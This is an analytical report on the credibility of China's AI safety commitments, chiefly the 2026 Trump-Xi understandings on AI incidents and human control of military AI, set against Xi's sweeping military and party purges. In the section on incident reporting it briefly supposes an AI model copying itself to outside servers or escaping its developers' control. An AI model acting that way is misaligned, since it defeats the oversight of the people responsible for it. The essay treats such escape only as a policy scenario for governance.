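# Elite instability in autocracies and the credibility of their AI safety commitments

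## What makes a government's promise credible?

Governments have begun to make each other promises about artificial intelligence (AI), such as to talk regularly about its dangers or to keep people in charge of weapons that use it. An AI safety commitment is a promise by a state or company to limit, test or disclose AI systems, or to keep them under human control. It has value only if others believe it. Political scientists call a commitment credible when others have reason to expect that it will hold even after breaking it becomes tempting. Whether authoritarian governments can make credible commitments is an old question, since a few people hold power in these states and senior officials can disappear suddenly.

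China in 2026 is a puzzling case. On 24 January its Ministry of National Defense announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's top general. According to *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* (2026), a set of essays from the Washington think tank CSIS, this and other removals left one general serving beside China's leader, Xi Jinping, on the Central Military Commission (CMC), which commands the armed forces and their nuclear weapons. On 19 November Xi met US President Donald Trump in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview the next day that the two had agreed that humans must stay involved in major military uses of AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

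Removing generals who might defy Xi could make his promises more credible, but it could also weaken promises about how the army behaves, because commanders need to stay in their posts long enough to carry them out.

### The commitment problem

The commitment problem arises because a government can make a promise sincerely and later find that keeping it is no longer in its interest. Others know this, so they discount the promise from the start, and agreements that would have benefited everyone never happen.

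The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2024* (2024), which announced the award to Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, gives an example. Crowds threaten a revolution, and the rulers offer economic reforms if everyone goes home. The rulers may mean it, but once the crowds leave, the rulers no longer have a reason to follow through, and the crowds can see that coming. The Nobel committee, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for Acemoglu, Johnson, and Robinson* (2024), called such a promise from an autocrat "typically not credible". The rulers' only way out may be to hand over power, which works because they can then no longer go back on their word.

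States cannot make their promises to one another credible by handing the decision to a higher authority, because there is none. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why governments fight when some settlement would leave both better off, and found essentially two reasons why rational leaders might do so. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. The other is the commitment problem. A state that expects to be much stronger next year has little reason to honour a bargain that reflects this year's balance of strength, so its rival may prefer to fight now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this logic to AI and concludes that commitment problems add significantly to the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state builds superintelligence.

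Instability matters even when nobody is dishonest, as a simple example shows. Suppose an agreement is worth one unit a year to each side for as long as both honour it. A government that secretly breaks it gains five extra units at once, but the agreement then ends. The continuation chance is the probability that, if the agreement is in force this year, both sides will still honour it next year. If that chance is 90 per cent, the future years are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or nine units, so keeping the agreement is better than breaking it. If it is 80 per cent, the future years are worth only four units, and breaking the agreement is better. The two choices are equally good at about 83 per cent.

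These numbers are invented, and real leaders also weigh their reputation and their other dealings with the same partner. Still, the governments in the example have changed only how long they expect the agreement to last, not how much they think it is worth. Each government's calculation also depends on how long it expects the other to keep its promise. If Washington expects a Chinese promise to lapse with the next upheaval in Beijing, it has less reason to keep its own.

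### Four tests of a promise

A government that wants to rely on another's promise has to satisfy itself about authority, intention, capacity and visibility.

Authority means that the person making the promise can bind the state. A foreign minister may sign an agreement that the army refuses to accept, and a president may make one that the next president drops. Democracies have this problem too. A US president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to make a treaty, and a spoken understanding between Trump and Xi would not bind Trump's successor.

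Intention is the ruler's wish to keep the promise, both when he makes it and in later years. It depends partly on what he would lose by breaking it. He can lose trade or trust abroad, and he may also be weakened politically at home. Scholars call the domestic political damage from backing down on a public promise an audience cost.

Capacity is the state's ability to do what its leader has promised. For example, keeping a human in charge of military AI decisions requires written orders, software settings, training and records in every command that uses such systems, and people to prepare and enforce them. Visibility is outsiders' ability to tell whether the state has done any of this. Their methods of checking are called verification.

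The remedy depends on which test a government fails. Penalties and rewards can work on a ruler who is tempted to cheat. They do little for a ruler who means to comply but whose ministries cannot manage it; he needs time, money or technical help. If the only problem is that foreigners cannot see what he is doing, inspectors may solve it, provided he lets them in.

### Party rule and one-man rule

Autocracies differ in who holds the power to make such promises. In a party regime, an organisation such as a communist party controls policy and appointments. In a personalist regime, a single leader does, regardless of the constitution. In a military regime, a group of senior officers makes the decisions. Actual governments mix these features and shift from one type towards another. Personalisation is the shift of decisions and appointments from institutions to a single leader.

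The elite are the few hundred officials, officers and party figures who keep the ruler in power or run the state for him. In a purge, the ruler removes some of them, usually suddenly and outside any regular schedule, whether or not they are guilty of anything. Ordinary retirement and the turnover that comes with a scheduled party congress are not purges.

Coup-proofing is the set of measures that make it harder for the elite to remove the ruler. He can build up rival security forces, divide commands so that no general controls too many troops, and promote loyal officers ahead of able ones. These measures tend to make the army less of a threat to him but also worse at coordinated work.

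China is by its own rules a party regime. The Communist Party stands above the state, and at every level down to the small town, the Party's leader outranks the head of the local government, according to *China Primer* (2026), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. Foreigners usually call Xi Jinping "President", but the presidency carries limited responsibilities. His power comes from two party posts, general secretary and chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC). The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, formally serves the Party and not the country.

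On paper, authority flows upwards through elections. A party congress meets every five years and elects the Central Committee, which has 205 full members and meets at least once a year. The Central Committee elects the Politburo and its seven-member Standing Committee, which act for it between meetings. The Politburo had 24 members when it took office in 2022 and 23 by April 2026, after one expulsion. The Party's constitution (translation published by China Daily, 2023) allows only the Central Committee to decide major national policies and bars any member from deciding a major issue alone, "whatever his or her position". Yet it also requires members to uphold Xi's "core position" and gives the chairman of the CMC "overall responsibility" for that body's work. Readers can find support in the text for either collective or personal rule.

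In practice, rule in China has become more personal. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding China's Political System* (2010) still described power as "diffuse, complex, and at times highly competitive". Lawrence (2021), in *China's Political System in Charts*, judged that Xi's 2018 reorganisation had strengthened the Party at the expense of the state. In 2022 Xi broke with custom and took a third term as head of the Party. Zhang Youxia's fall fits the same pattern. He was accused, among other things, of trampling on the "chairman responsibility system", which the political scientist Thomas Christensen, in the CSIS essays, reads as a convoluted way of saying that the general did not respect Xi's control of the army.

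The formal bodies still exist, however. *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (Xinhua, the state news agency, 21 September 2026) describes a Politburo meeting that approved the case against Zhang for bribery, disloyalty and forming cliques, and left his expulsion from the Party for the Central Committee to confirm at its next full session. Observers disagree about how much such steps constrain Xi, but he at least still finds them worth taking.

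China's diplomats work for the government, but its soldiers answer to the Central Military Commission, and the two chains of command meet only at the top of the Party. A ministry that negotiates limits on military AI therefore has no power to impose them on the PLA. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), the official Chinese-language report of Xi's meeting with Trump in Shenzhen, lists four officials who sat in with Xi. None is an officer, although the list ends with "and others", so one may have been in the room.

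Officials can also change jobs without a purge. Xinhua's *What to know about election of delegates to 21st CPC National Congress* (2026) reports that 2,360 delegates will elect a new Central Committee at the next party congress, in the second half of 2027. The Congressional Research Service noted that, as of April 2026, Xi had not indicated whether he would seek a fourth term. So within about a year of the Shenzhen meeting, many of the people who would have to carry out its results may hold different jobs.

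### How turmoil among the elite could weaken a promise

Elite turmoil could damage a promise by four routes, each of which bears on different tests.

| What happens | How the promise could suffer | Tests at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Purges remove people | The officials who negotiated the agreement, or who know how to apply it, are gone, and their successors may not dare to defend a disgraced colleague's work | Authority, capacity |
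| One man decides | Nobody at home can hold the ruler to his word if he changes his mind | Intention |
| Coup-proofing divides institutions | Rival bodies do not share information, and the ruler fears that inspectors will expose the arrangements that protect him | Capacity, visibility |
| Fear bends information | Subordinates report compliance that has not happened, and the ruler repeats it abroad in good faith | Capacity, visibility |

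The last of these routes is the information problem, in which officials who fear the ruler hide bad news from him, so his power reduces what he knows. Christensen worries that this will lead Xi to overrate China's army in a crisis. If generals lost their posts partly for voicing realistic doubts about readiness for war, their replacements have a strong incentive to report only good news. The same habit would be as much of a problem for an AI agreement, since an officer who is afraid to admit that a unit cannot fight is unlikely to report that its software breaks a rule the leader announced in person.

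None of this is certain to happen, and some of it could work the other way. One-man rule makes it clearer to foreign governments whose word counts, and purges can leave a more obedient army. John Culver of the Brookings Institution, also writing for CSIS, expects Xi's campaign to harm readiness over the next few years while making the force more politically reliable. Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University goes further and expects the officers who move up to be better educated and more technically literate than the ones they replace. If he is right, China's capacity to carry out an AI agreement may dip and then recover. But a capable and obedient army is also better placed to break an agreement quietly if its leader tells it to, so greater capacity would not show that China intends to comply. The mechanisms alone cannot show how often personalist rulers break their agreements,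 which requires statistics on past treaties.

### Why AI promises are harder to check than missile counts

Arms control developed around objects that outsiders could count. A missile silo is large, takes months to build and stays in place, so satellites can photograph it. Two governments can agree to limit their launchers, and each can check the other's declared total against its own satellite images. A ruler's sincerity therefore matters less than it otherwise would.

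A rule that humans must take part in military decisions is hard to verify and easy to reverse. It governs the seconds before a weapon fires, and no satellite can see whether an officer weighed a target or merely clicked to approve a machine's choice. The same drone can fly with or without a human in control, and a software update can switch it between the two overnight. An inspector who watches a careful demonstration in peacetime learns little about the settings a commander would choose in a war. Logs of past decisions would be better evidence, but they would also reveal how an army fights, so few armies would hand them over, and an outsider would struggle to prove that a set of logs was complete.

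The wording of the Shenzhen understanding adds to the difficulty. Bessent spoke of human involvement in "any" military decision and then, in the same sentence, of a ban on autonomy for "major" military actions, which is a much narrower rule. In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to remain under human control always, with no mention of military decisions. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, as Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported nine days after the meeting. The AI safety channel that the two leaders agreed to set up in September, described in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), would let officials question each other but would not by itself let them check the answers.

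When outsiders cannot see whether a government is complying, they have to judge its authority, intentions and capacity, and a purge makes all three harder to assess from abroad. Some AI promises are easier to check than others. Training the largest models takes great numbers of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town, and a foreign government can look for both. A limit on the size of training runs would therefore be easier to check, more like a missile count than a rule about who approves a strike, although a determined government could still cheat by spreading the work over many smaller sites.

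## What has China promised about AI?

Outsiders would struggle to check most of what China has promised other governments about AI. Since 2023 it has signed a declaration on AI risks, joined the United States in a statement about nuclear weapons, and agreed to hold talks and open a line for reporting accidents. If Bessent's account of Shenzhen is right, it has also agreed to keep humans in major military decisions. None of these promises is a treaty, so a government that breaks one may lose trust abroad but does not break international law. No court or inspectorate is responsible for deciding whether a promise has been broken, so anyone accusing China of a breach has only the wording to rely on.

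### From Bletchley to Lima

China made the first of these promises on 1 November 2023, when it joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. The signatories warned of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models, said the companies that build them have a strong responsibility to test them, and resolved to support shared safety research. They also recognised that approaches might differ with national circumstances. This makes the declaration almost impossible to break, because China could leave a dangerous model untested and argue that it was following its own approach.

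It is easier to check whether a government has kept a promise to talk. Biden and Xi agreed in California that same month to address AI risks through talks between their governments, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint text. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. No second round followed before Biden left office, and in July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms. Both sides could see that the AI talks had stopped, but they had set no date for another meeting, so neither could say the other had broken its word.

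In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" on military AI, which called for human control over every step critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. China declined to join, although it had signed a vaguer call for responsible military AI in The Hague the year before. On 16 November 2024, Xi and Biden met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting.

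The Lima sentence covers less than the Seoul text. It promises only that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If an AI system misread radar signals and warned Xi that missiles were heading for Beijing, he could order a launch without breaking the promise, because a human would have made the decision. Foreign governments also couldn't see a breach, since it would happen deep inside China's nuclear command system. China will probably keep the promise anyway, because Xi gives up nothing by doing so. He has spent years gathering control of the army into his own hands and is unlikely to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war.

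In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed voluntary safety commitments drafted by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body that works under China's industry ministry. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be open about what the models can and cannot do. Several of these companies publish models that anyone can download, so foreign laboratories can partly check compliance by testing whether those models help with dangerous requests. The laboratories cannot see which tests a company ran before release or what it did about the results.

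### Two texts for one agreement

Talks between the governments resumed under Trump, who visited Beijing in May 2026. Specialists in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum published by Stanford University's DigiChina, were unsure how much the summit's new channels for consultation would achieve. Researchers at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai were more hopeful, and wrote that the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

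On 20 September Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York for economic talks, and the two teams also discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI between the two sides, although the two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva. Xi's state visit to Washington began three days later, and when it ended each government published its own list of results.

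The Chinese list is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), in which AI is item seven. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the two passages on AI together. They match almost clause for clause, with four differences.

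| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Scope of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The names differ because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", by which his administration means AI in general. The White House said Xi had agreed to the new term, CBS News reported, but the Chinese text does not use it. For most researchers, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could therefore cite the American wording and argue that the model involved was not superintelligent.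 The broader Chinese wording would leave less room for that excuse.

Neither text defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or names an office to receive reports. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue in November will discuss"), by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, discusses some of these gaps, drawing on conversations with people involved in the Chinese negotiations. It put the classification of risks first on the agenda, since the two governments cannot warn each other of a "major risk" until they agree what one is. Next came rules on which events to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share and what happens if a government fails to report. It gave a model escaping its developers' control as an example of an event that both governments would need to know about at once.

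Until the two governments settle those rules, nobody can prove that the promise has been broken. Even with rules in place, outsiders would learn of a failure to report only if the incident came to light some other way.

The Chinese text puts the summit's military result in a closing paragraph, separate from the eight numbered items. It says the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Such memoranda are normally political documents with no legal force. The Associated Press, in *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), called the Chinese statement "light on details". The military paragraph does not mention AI, and the item on the AI channel does not mention the armed forces. If an autonomous Chinese drone strayed towards an American ship, it is unclear which of the two lines officers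 on either side should use. It is easy to see whether the memorandum has been signed, but much harder to know in advance whether a Chinese officer would pick up the telephone in a crisis.

The September texts also leave out human control. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Xi told Trump on 24 September that AI "must be kept under human control" and that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse. Two days later, Foreign Minister Wang Yi described jointly preventing misuse as something both presidents had agreed on, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), but the official list of eight results includes neither point.

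### What happened in Shenzhen

The Shenzhen understanding of 19 November is the most ambitious of these promises, but it has no agreed text. The American version is a television interview in which Bessent described the rule more and more narrowly. By the end, AsiaOne reported, he was saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general could satisfy that wording by ordering an offensive and then letting machines pick every target for a month.

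In the Chinese account, Xi says AI should be something that "always remains under human control", which is close to what he said in Washington in September. Xinhua attributes this statement to Xi alone, but reports in the same article that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship. Chinese officials choose such verbs carefully in summit accounts. On the published evidence, China has stated a general position on human control but has not confirmed a bilateral rule about military operations.

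Bessent may still be right. Leaders often agree privately to things that one side prefers not to publish, and China has not contradicted him. But a Chinese officer looking for instructions would find nothing in Xinhua's report that applies to his unit, and an American diplomat who complained of a breach could cite only an American official's interview. Xi's statement with Biden is narrower, but both governments' accounts include it.

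It is also unclear whether the dialogue due in November took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries would use a dialogue in Shenzhen to share methods of testing models and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"), appeared in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, five days after the summit, with a picture caption that still described the next round as scheduled for that month. Xinhua's account of the summit mentions no separate session on AI.

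The two governments kept their first deadline if officials met quietly, and even if they did not, either government could claim that the presidents' conversation was the promised "exchange". The September texts do not specify who should attend, how long the talks should last or whether anyone should report on them, so there is no clear way to check even the simplest of these commitments.

### Who in China would have to keep the promises

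The split between China's diplomats and its military is one example of a wider gap between the people who spoke for China and the people who would have to carry out its commitments.

| Undertaking | Who spoke for China | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Science ministry | Regulators and AI companies |
| Geneva talks, 2024 | Foreign ministry | Foreign ministry |
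| Lima statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Xi | CMC and the nuclear forces |
| Company commitments, 2024 | Industry alliance | The 17 companies |
| AI Dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Xi, after talks led by He Lifeng | No ministry named; regulators hold the information |
| Military crisis memorandum, 2026 | The armed forces | CMC and regional commands |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Xi, by Bessent's account | CMC and every unit that uses AI |

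If a model at a company in Hangzhou copied itself to outside servers, the company would probably tell the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. That agency checks public chatbots before they launch, and its rules require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. The industry ministry might hear too, since it oversees the sector and its technical standards. Neither agency runs the talks with Washington. Somebody would have to decide that the accident was serious enough to disclose to a rival, and that decision would almost certainly go up to the Party leadership. Chinese regulators could learn of the accident within hours, but Beijing might take days to tell Washington or might not tell it at all.

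Foreign researchers can also talk to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. It is a network of existing universities and laboratories and includes some of China's most respected AI scientists. It can compare test methods with foreigners and advise Chinese ministries, which suits the kind of exchange Bessent described. It has no power to order a company to stop training a model and no authority over the armed forces.

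He Lifeng sits on the Politburo, deals regularly with Bessent and can take a proposal to Xi more easily than a vice-minister could. But his role also ties AI safety to the trade dispute. In September the presidents extended their tariff truce by only two months, and its future now depends on a meeting in Miami in mid-December. If those talks fail, the AI Dialogue may stop too, even if neither side has any complaint about AI.

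### What became of the negotiators

Wu Zhaohui, a computer scientist and vice-minister of science and technology, represented China at Bletchley. He left the ministry soon afterwards for a senior post at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organisation. The ministry had already lost some of its functions in a reorganisation that began in March 2023. So within about a year, both the official who signed for China and the ministry he represented mattered less to AI policy. The declaration required so little that this probably made no practical difference.

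The change at the industry ministry was more sudden. Its minister, Jin Zhuanglong, dropped out of public view around the end of 2024, as the 17 companies were signing their commitments, and the government replaced him in the spring of 2025 without explaining why. The companies' promises did not depend on him, and there is no sign that his departure caused them to lapse. In April 2025, during the tariff dispute, China also abruptly replaced its senior trade negotiator, Wang Shouwen. The trade talks continued, and by September 2026 the discussions on AI were taking place through the same channel.

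The losses are heaviest in the army. When Xi made the Lima statement, his two vice-chairmen on the Central Military Commission were the generals He Weidong and Zhang Youxia, and both have since been purged. Xi remains in office, but the officers who would turn a general statement about human control into orders and training are largely new.

The two most senior civilians in the talks have kept their posts. Wang Yi was still foreign minister in September 2026, and He Lifeng led the talks in New York. Both are in their seventies, past the customary retirement age for Politburo members, so the party congress in 2027 may remove them without a purge.

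Turnover has been more complete on the American side. Biden left office nine weeks after Lima, along with the advisers who had handled the Geneva talks for him. Trump's administration then took most of a year and a half to restart formal talks on AI, with different officials and a different name for the technology. But China knew when Biden's term would end and could plan for it, whereas nobody outside a small circle in Beijing could have foreseen the fall of Zhang Youxia.

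### Does Beijing mean it?

Some evidence suggests that Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI. Xi raised the concern with Trump in September and again in November, when he could have spoken only about trade and Taiwan. The Party's Central Committee called in July 2024 for a system to supervise AI safety, and two months later a national standards body published a framework that listed loss of human control among the risks. Both documents address Chinese officials and companies, so there was little reason to write them to impress foreigners. Yuyuan Tantian's questions about escaped models are also practical, such as how many hours a country should have to report an accident, and a government that wanted only publicity would not need to answer them.

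The other reading is that Beijing uses AI safety to gain standing. At Bletchley, Wu told the summit that all countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI", a phrase aimed at American limits on chip exports. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a broad statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. This made Beijing look like the more cooperative power while requiring little of it. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should learn from each other's strengths and "not guard against each other". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, a reporter asked the foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, about an agreement on AI supply chains that Washington had signed with nine other countries. She replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles around it, according to China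 News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). On the same day, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access to advanced chips further. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the dispute over chips remained open after the summit.

A government can both worry about runaway AI and enjoy being treated as an equal in talks about it. American motives are just as mixed. Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding as a major achievement in the same interview in which he called Chinese models "dangerous" and insisted that American laboratories keep their lead. Which motive would win if they conflicted matters for judging whether the promises will last. A government gains standing by attending the talks and signing the text, so one that mainly wanted standing would have no reason to report its own accidents. A government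 that feared the technology would sometimes accept the embarrassment of reporting them in return for early warning from the other side.

China has not yet had to make that choice in public. Nothing it has signed requires it to disclose a failure or let a foreigner test an unreleased model, and the United States has not accepted such a duty towards China either. The first serious accident at a Chinese laboratory would be a real test if Washington could find out about it independently.

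## How far have China's purges gone, and why?

A Chinese official who had to report an AI accident to Washington would need to know the system and feel secure in his job. Since mid-2023, Xi has removed many of the people who ran the armed forces and a smaller number of ministers, diplomats and heads of state companies. How much this threatens China's AI safety commitments depends on which offices the purges have emptied and whether the purges are likely to continue.

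### Two members left out of seven

The first official removed was Qin Gang, the foreign minister, who disappeared from public view on 25 June 2023 and lost his post a month later. Within a week of his removal, Xi had also replaced the commander of the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based nuclear missiles, and its political commissar, the party official who leads the force jointly with the commander. The most senior cases since then are listed below.

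| Who | Office | First public sign | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister, CMC member | Out of sight from late August 2023 | Dismissal in October 2023, expulsion from the Party in June 2024 |
| Miao Hua | CMC member in charge of political work | Suspension in November 2024 | Expulsion on 17 October 2025 |
| He Weidong | CMC vice-chairman, Politburo member | Out of sight after 11 March 2025 | Expulsion on 17 October 2025 |
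| Zhang Youxia | Senior CMC vice-chairman, Politburo member | Investigation announced on 24 January 2026 | Loss of state CMC seat on 28 August, expulsion on 21 September |
| Liu Zhenli | CMC member, chief of the Joint Staff Department | Investigation announced on 24 January 2026 | Same dates as Zhang Youxia |
| Ma Xingrui | Politburo member, former party chief of Xinjiang | Absent from top-level meetings from late 2025 | Loss of his seat in the legislature in June 2026, expulsion in July |

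Months can pass between the first sign of a purge and an official explanation. The Jamestown Foundation's *Purges in the PLA and Military-Industrial Complex, April 2023–July 2025* (2025), a list from a Washington research group, records the last public appearance of He Weidong, the second-ranking officer in the Chinese army. He then missed a tree-planting ceremony that other top officers attended, and a conference on relations with China's neighbours. The Ministry of National Defense announced his expulsion seven months after he vanished. Until then, foreign governments could only guess whether he still held his job.

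The Party removed Zhang Youxia in stages. China has a party Central Military Commission and a state one, which are formally separate but work as one. On 28 August the legislature's standing committee removed him from the state commission, and AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) noted that no one had yet announced his removal from the party commission. The Politburo approved his expulsion from the Party and the army on 21 September, Xinhua reported that day. Three days later Xi was in Washington for talks with Trump.

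That leaves two people on the CMC, Xi himself and General Zhang Shengmin, who has spent his career on discipline and personnel, made his name by investigating other officers, and has not commanded troops in operations. Zhang rose to vice-chairman in October 2025 and joined the Politburo a year later, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). So only Xi now has the standing to turn a summit understanding on military AI into orders for the whole army.

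### Thirty-three names

The Central Committee met in Beijing from 26 to 29 October 2026, with 162 full members and 117 alternates (reserves for full seats) attending, according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). The 2022 party congress had elected 205 full members and 171 alternates. Loo (2026), in *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*, called the turnout of 279 the lowest at such a meeting in decades, down from 315 a year earlier.

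The meeting confirmed penalties for 33 people, a count established by the names in the Chinese text of the communiqué. The Politburo had already imposed these penalties on 17 civilians and 16 officers. The committee reviewed 34 cases, 18 from the Party's discipline commission and 16 from the CMC, but the list of confirmed penalties omits Li Yunze, a financial regulator. Both Loo and NPR's *Key takeaways from this week's political meeting in Beijing* (2026) give the penalty as expulsion from the Party. Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says ‘eliminated dangers’ after 33 expelled* (2026) called the number a record.

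The empty seats are a looser measure because people were absent for different reasons. Of the 376 people elected in 2022, 97 were missing, and NPR reported that many of them are believed to be under investigation. But the 97 also include people the Party had expelled at earlier meetings and a few who may have been ill or dead. Chen Gang of the National University of Singapore estimated for Loo that the Party has expelled about a fifth of the full members, more than at any time since China's economic reforms began in the late 1970s. They had joined the committee after ten years of Xi's anti-corruption campaign, so he or his staff had presumably vetted them.

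Qin Gang does not appear in counts of expulsions. The Central Committee accepted his resignation in July 2024 and still called him "comrade", which suggests he stayed in the Party. Any foreign government that had relied on him still lost its contact.

### How absent generals become statistics

Most published figures for the military purge come from CSIS. In *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) compiled a database of generals and lieutenant generals. They found that China had officially purged 36 of them since 2022 and that another 65 were missing or possibly purged, for a total of 101. They counted an officer as officially purged if an announcement said he had lost his post or his party membership. They identified the other 65 by noting who missed important meetings that an officer of that rank would normally attend. At the Central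 Committee's meeting in October 2025, for example, 14 generals and five lieutenant generals were absent, not counting those the Party had already expelled.

An officer can miss a meeting because he is ill, abroad or on duty. Investigators can also question him for some months before he returns to work. Wang Qiang, who led the Central Theater Command, which covers Beijing, disappeared and probably faced investigation, then came back and was replaced only later. Some missing officers may also have retired without any announcement.

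The total is sensitive to such cases. If three-quarters of the 65 were purged, it would be about 85, and if half were, it would be under 70. The share of posts affected varies even more. Taylor Fravel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writing for CSIS, compared the 101 names with 176 senior posts and found that purges had affected about 52 per cent of them. Counting only the 36 confirmed cases, the share would not be much above 20 per cent, even if each officer had held a different post.

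Later events have mostly supported the higher figures. In February 2026 Lin and colleagues could name only one regional commander whom the Party had formally expelled, Lin Xiangyang of the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan. They listed the rest as dismissed, suspended or missing. The names from the October plenum include Huang Ming and Wang Haijiang, who had led the Northern and Western commands. The delay occurs because the Central Committee has to review the cases of its own members and usually meets once a year. An officer can therefore be listed as missing for many months after the Party has decided his fate.

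The database can also miss people. It leaves out everyone below lieutenant general because there is too little public information about lower ranks, and those are the officers who would write the detailed rules for using AI in a brigade or on a ship. A general with no public engagements can vanish without anyone noticing. Losing a seat in the legislature is another early clue, which Saxena, in *No One Left Behind*, a newsletter on the Chinese military, calls the "visible first domino". Ju Qiansheng lost his seat in August, which suggests he is in trouble, but he is not among the 33.

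Two American government counts use other definitions. The Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military lists 43 officers purged between 2023 and December 2025, before the fall of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. *Corruption in the People's Liberation Army*, from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, covers only the top of the military, where the CMC shrank from seven members in 2023 to two in 2026. This count is the smallest and the least open to error, because the CMC's membership is public.

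### Missiles, networks and weapons contracts

The purges have hit the Rocket Force harder than any other service. China has officially purged all four of its past commanders, and Lin and colleagues trace much of this to corrupt purchasing dating back to the force's creation in 2015. The purges have also hit the army's weapons buyers. Li Shangfu ran the army's Equipment Development Department before he became defence minister, and the Party accused him of having "polluted" the equipment sector. Zhang Youxia had earlier led the body that bought the army's weapons. A rule that keeps a human in control of a weapon would have to be applied in the contracts and acceptance tests that such a department handles, so its repeated upheavals matter more for AI than the loss of a provincial garrison commander would.

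The units that run the army's networks have fared better but have not escaped the purges. Ju Qiansheng commanded the Strategic Support Force, which handled space and cyber operations until Xi broke it up in April 2024. In February 2026, Lin and colleagues found that the leaders of the Cyberspace Force, its successor for cyber operations, were still in place. They thought that Li Wei, the political commissar of another successor, the Information Support Force, had probably fallen. Li is on the October list. In June, the journalist Phoebe Zhang (2026) reported on a further group of officers in *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive*. The article is indexed under the Cyberspace Force, which may mean that one of them had served there. According to the Asia Society's *PLA Watch 25*, the summer's removals also reached the Air Force, which had until then lost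 fewer leaders than the other services.

Among civilians, the purge has reached the defence industry and, in one case, AI policy. The October list includes Jin Zhuanglong, the industry minister who disappeared as Chinese companies were signing their AI commitments. At least five of the 17 civilians had run state companies that build missiles, warships, rockets or nuclear plants. They include Yu Jianfeng, the former chairman of the China National Nuclear Corporation, and Ma Xingrui, who managed a space and missile company before he went into politics. Liu Jianchao, who ran the Party's own foreign affairs department, is also on the list. NPR reported that he had once been tipped to become foreign minister.

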